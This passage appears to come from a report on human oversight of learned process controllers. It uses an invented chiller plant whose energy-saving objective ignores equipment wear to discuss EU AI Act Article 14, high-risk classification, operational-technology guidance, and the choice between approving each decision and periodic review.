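Software for monitoring control loops has been sold for decades, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports successful use at large sites. It is harder to establish how many plants use it or which methods they find useful. Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016) surveyed industrial users for *The current state of control loop performance monitoring* because it was unclear which of the many published methods worked in practice.

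Better evidence shows that many controllers need attention. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller graded 26,000 PID controllers from many industries. They rated 16 percent excellent, 16 percent acceptable, 22 percent fair and 10 percent poor. The remaining 36 percent were in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time, in some cases for good reasons. Almost two decades later, the IEEE Control Systems Society gave a similar figure, with about 40 percent of loops satisfactory or better.

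Predictive controllers also commonly deliver only half of their original benefit within three years of installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*. The article cites surveys in which advanced controllers were running 86 percent of the time at Shell and 77 percent at ethylene plants. These figures are old and describe conventional software, and learned controllers may do better or worse.

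The neglect is partly due to a shortage of people. Desborough and Miller estimated that a typical control engineer was responsible for 200 to 400 basic controllers. At ten minutes each, checking 300 would take more than a working week. Lee's *Development of an integrated monitoring system for model predictive control* describes the same difficulty with predictive controllers, which take time and experience to check by hand. Automatic monitoring helps, but somebody still has to act on what it finds. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) argues that plants need good maintenance practices as well as monitoring technology.

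Honeywell's software ranks problems by financial impact to help engineers decide which to look at first. That is reasonable when the usual problem is a controller that saves less than it should. The chiller plant's controller saves more every month, so it would rank near the bottom unless someone had assigned a cost to equipment wear.

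## Legal and official requirements for human oversight

The plant's owner normally decides whether anyone charts the chiller starts or looks at the chart. A law could instead require somebody to supervise the controller and entitle that person to the information they need to do it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a requirement of this kind, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most controllers that just save energy or money will probably fall outside that class.

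### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act obliges the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the invented chiller plant of section 1, they might mean this:

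| Overseers must be able to | At the chiller plant |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Know that the controller ignores wear, and see how often it starts the chillers |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output | Keep checking after months of good results |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell an early start before hot weather from a needless one |
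| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Keep a second chiller running against the controller's choice |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Return the plant to the baseline controller |

The cooling trials and the Yokkaichi column already had an off switch. The requirement in the first row is the most likely to expose a wrong objective, because a provider could list "takes no account of wear" among the system's limitations. This would take little effort and would show the operator where to look. But a provider can list only the omissions it knows about, and the owner may understand wear better than the provider does. Monitoring for unexpected performance would help less, because this controller saves energy, as everybody expected.

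Article 14 also aims only to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that arise when people use the system as intended. Having to replace a chiller early is not such a risk, but a cooling failure at a hospital could be.

### The high-risk category

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess that product, as with certain lifts and pressure equipment. It can also have one of the uses listed in Annex III.

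Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include refineries, chemical plants or the cooling of ordinary buildings. A European counterpart of the Yokkaichi controller could therefore count as high-risk only under the product rules.

Even in a listed sector, few systems are likely to qualify as high-risk. The Commission published its interpretation in May 2026 as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. The draft also requires a government to have designated the deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, so the same software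 could be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) says national authorities will still start from them, and reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### An optimizer that only saves energy or cost

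The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and addressed optimizers directly. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of performance optimization, efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

An energy optimizer is therefore outside the high-risk class unless it could hurt somebody by going wrong. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of where the line might fall. Software that optimizes an electricity grid by forecasting demand is outside the class because other systems handle the core safety functions. Software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is also outside it. The Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but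 it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm.

Software that adjusts traffic lights is covered, and so is a system that gives some road users priority to improve the flow of traffic, since a malfunction could cause crashes. These systems act on the road directly, whereas the grid software only produces forecasts for others to use. An optimizing controller in closed loop also acts directly, which would make it more likely to be covered.

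Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check.

In an invented example, a water company's controller minimizes the electricity its pumps use and learns to lower the pressure at night. If the pressure fell too far, polluted groundwater could seep into the pipes, so the exception might make this controller high-risk. But if a separate system keeps the pressure above a safe minimum, the company could argue, as in the demand-forecasting example, that this system performs the safety function and the controller is exempt. Separate protection is good engineering, but it could also remove the legal duty to oversee the controller, including for slow changes that the protection would never detect.

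It is also debatable whether a wrong objective is a "failure or malfunctioning", because the software does what its designers built it to do. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* suggests that it can be, through the example of a system that targets agricultural spraying. The system may be intended only to use chemicals efficiently, yet it counts as a safety component because it could endanger people nearby if it did not adequately account for them. Failing to account for them is an omission from the objective in the sense of section 1. By this reasoning, an optimizer could be high-risk if its objective leaves out people's safety, but probably not if it leaves out only wear, since the exception for optimizers mentions only health and safety. The Act's general definition of a safety component does mention danger to property, so a lawyer might still argue that leaving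 out wear is enough.

### When the requirements start to apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anybody. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

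Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of a model already on the market, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This rule is hard to apply to a learned controller. BCOOLER, the cooling controller in section 7, retrained its networks every day while its design stayed much the same. Many small retrainings might together change how the controller operates the plant, but it is unclear whether they could ever count as a significant change in design.

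The 2026 amendments also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into a separate EU regulation on machines. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the Act's own, including those on human oversight.

Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk. These measures must take into account how staff will use the system, but companies do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. An owner could meet this duty with a short course on how the chiller controller works, and the course would be more useful if it covered what the controller ignores.

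### Operational technology and the electricity grid

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* encourages owners and operators of critical infrastructure to monitor the performance of their AI continuously and to give people a clear role in its decisions. The voluntary guidance covers AI in operational technology, which is the hardware and software, such as distributed control systems, used to run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart published it on 3 December 2025, together with other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

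The risks that CISA and its partners name include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Model drift is close to the subject of slow change, but a process model is $f$ in the notation of section 1, the controller's prediction of how the plant will respond. An engineer can check it by comparing predictions with results. The chiller controller predicts energy use well, so it would pass this check even though it mistakenly optimizes for energy use alone.

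Electricity regulators have issued binding rules on monitoring, including the American grid standards described in section 3. These rules apply to the operators' tools whether or not the tools contain AI.

| Document | Binding? | What people should monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance |
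| Commission's draft guidelines | No | Nothing, as they only help to classify systems |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | No | Performance, including drifting process models |
| US grid standards on alarms and data | Yes, for the grid companies they cover | Failed alarm software and poor data |

None of these documents explicitly requires anyone to check whether a controller's objective still matches what its owner wants. A company could include this check under "limitations" in Article 14, or under "performance" in the joint guidance if it defined performance broadly enough. The alarm standards in section 5 leave a similar gap.

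### Four conditions for effective oversight

The legal texts say little about how to tell whether oversight works. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define this more exactly. Faas and colleagues summarise a proposal by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if that person has all of the following:

- **Causal power:** the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
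- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** command of their own actions, which somebody who is exhausted or drunk may lack.
- **Fitting intentions:** the motivation to do the job properly.

Suppose the operator of the chiller plant is rested and conscientious and has an off switch, but cannot see what the controller is trading away. By this definition the oversight is ineffective, because the operator has causal power but not epistemic access.

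By the figures in section 1, returning to the old pattern of starts after 20 weeks would add 40 euros a day to the electricity bill but save 60 euros a day in wear. The operator sees only the electricity cost, so a careful operator would leave the controller on.

Poor information can also weaken the other conditions. An operator who has stopped the controller twice and found nothing wrong may be reluctant to stop it again. If the company pays a bonus for energy savings, the operator has a personal reason to ignore the noise of another chiller starting. The switch gives only crude causal power, because it stops the useful forecasting along with the harmful cycling. Adding a penalty for each start to the objective would be better, but the operator probably can't do that.

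Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. Their warning mainly concerns people who lack the power to act. The chiller operator has that power, but would face the same unfairness if the owner later asked why nobody had stopped the controller.

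The conditions are hard for one person to meet. Gaube and colleagues point out that an organisation can divide oversight among several people, as long as it assigns each task explicitly. An operator might watch for immediate danger while an engineer examines the records. Together they could meet all four conditions, provided that somebody acts on the engineer's findings.

### Supervising every decision

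A company can organise this work in two main ways. It can have people supervise the controller as fast as it acts, or let the controller act alone within limits and review it periodically.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish two forms of close supervision. With a "human in the loop", the system can't proceed until a person approves its action. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can take over. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend requiring approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after an outage, and having a person monitor the system during steady operation.

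Close supervision can stop a bad action before it does damage, which no later review can do. Operators may also know things the software doesn't, such as that a contractor is working on a pump or that a hospital on the network is about to open a new ward. Operators who handle each decision also keep the skill they need to take over, which Bainbridge worried they would lose under automation.

An operator who approves decisions one at a time could miss a slow drift, because it does not appear in any single decision. Starting a chiller at 14:10 is reasonable whether it is the fourth start of the day or the eighth. A controller that acts every five minutes also makes 288 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take nearly two and a half hours, and the operator would be right to approve almost all of them. After a few weeks of this, many operators would approve without looking,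 or ask for automatic control as Google's did (section 7). Some decisions must also be made too quickly for a person to approve. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, where they would rely on automatic safeguards.

This reply is not an argument against a temporary approval period like the one at Yokkaichi (section 8). It is also compatible with requiring approval only for unusual actions, although somebody would have to decide what counts as unusual.

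### Bounded autonomy with periodic review

Bounded autonomy means letting a system act alone within limits that people have set. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar idea, bounded deployment, in detail. Designers restrict what the system may do, what it can connect to and how much damage it could cause. They also provide a way to undo its changes and require human approval at certain points. The paper is about general-purpose AI such as language models, but most of these measures also suit a chiller controller. For example, the controller might choose temperatures only within a fixed range and need an engineer's permission to widen that range.

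Periodic review suits the speed of objective drift. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study combined data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

How often to review depends on how fast the harm accumulates. At the chiller plant, daily starts rise by 0.2 a week, and each extra start costs the owner a net 5 euros. The number of extra starts after $n$ weeks is

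$$7\int_0^n 0.2\,t\,dt=0.7n^2.$$

| Weeks until the review | Extra starts by then | Net loss, euros |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 56 |
| 13 | 118 | 592 |
| 26 | 473 | 2,366 |

Under Modén and Lundh's rule in section 10, the accumulated loss should equal the cost of correcting it, so if a review costs about 600 euros, a quarterly review would be about right. A first review after four weeks might miss the problem, because the average would be only 0.4 starts a day above normal. That is about twice the random error of a four-week average if daily starts have a standard deviation of 1. After 13 weeks the difference would be unmistakable.

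The most serious objection is that the limits and the review, like the alarm list in section 5, can leave out whatever the objective left out. Reviewing more often would not help, and a signed approval might make everyone else less watchful. The reply is to choose what the review covers independently of the objective, for instance by using the hazard analysis in section 10, and to include people who see the plant differently, such as the mechanic. This makes an omission less likely but can't rule it out.

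The calculation also assumes that harm builds up gradually. If the controller were instead using up the plant's spare cooling, the loss would be zero until a chiller failed on a hot day, and then it could be very large. A required minimum reserve would protect the plant better than any schedule of reviews, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it.

Sharma and Pursiainen treat their forms of oversight as complementary, so a plant can combine them. Automatic protection can handle sudden danger, an operator can watch and intervene, and an engineer can review the trends. They also describe a "human in command" who sets the AI's goals and limits, a role they assign mainly to crises. To catch objective drift, someone also needs to fill this role in quiet periods, when nothing urgent prompts anyone to ask whether the goals are still right.

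That person also needs causal power. If an engineer discovers that the objective ignores wear, the vendor may be the only one who can change the formula, or even read it. McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure companies can use their procurement documents to demand compliance with the high-risk rules. The owner of a chiller plant that those rules don't cover could similarly use the purchase contract to list what the controller ignores and secure a right to have the objective changed.
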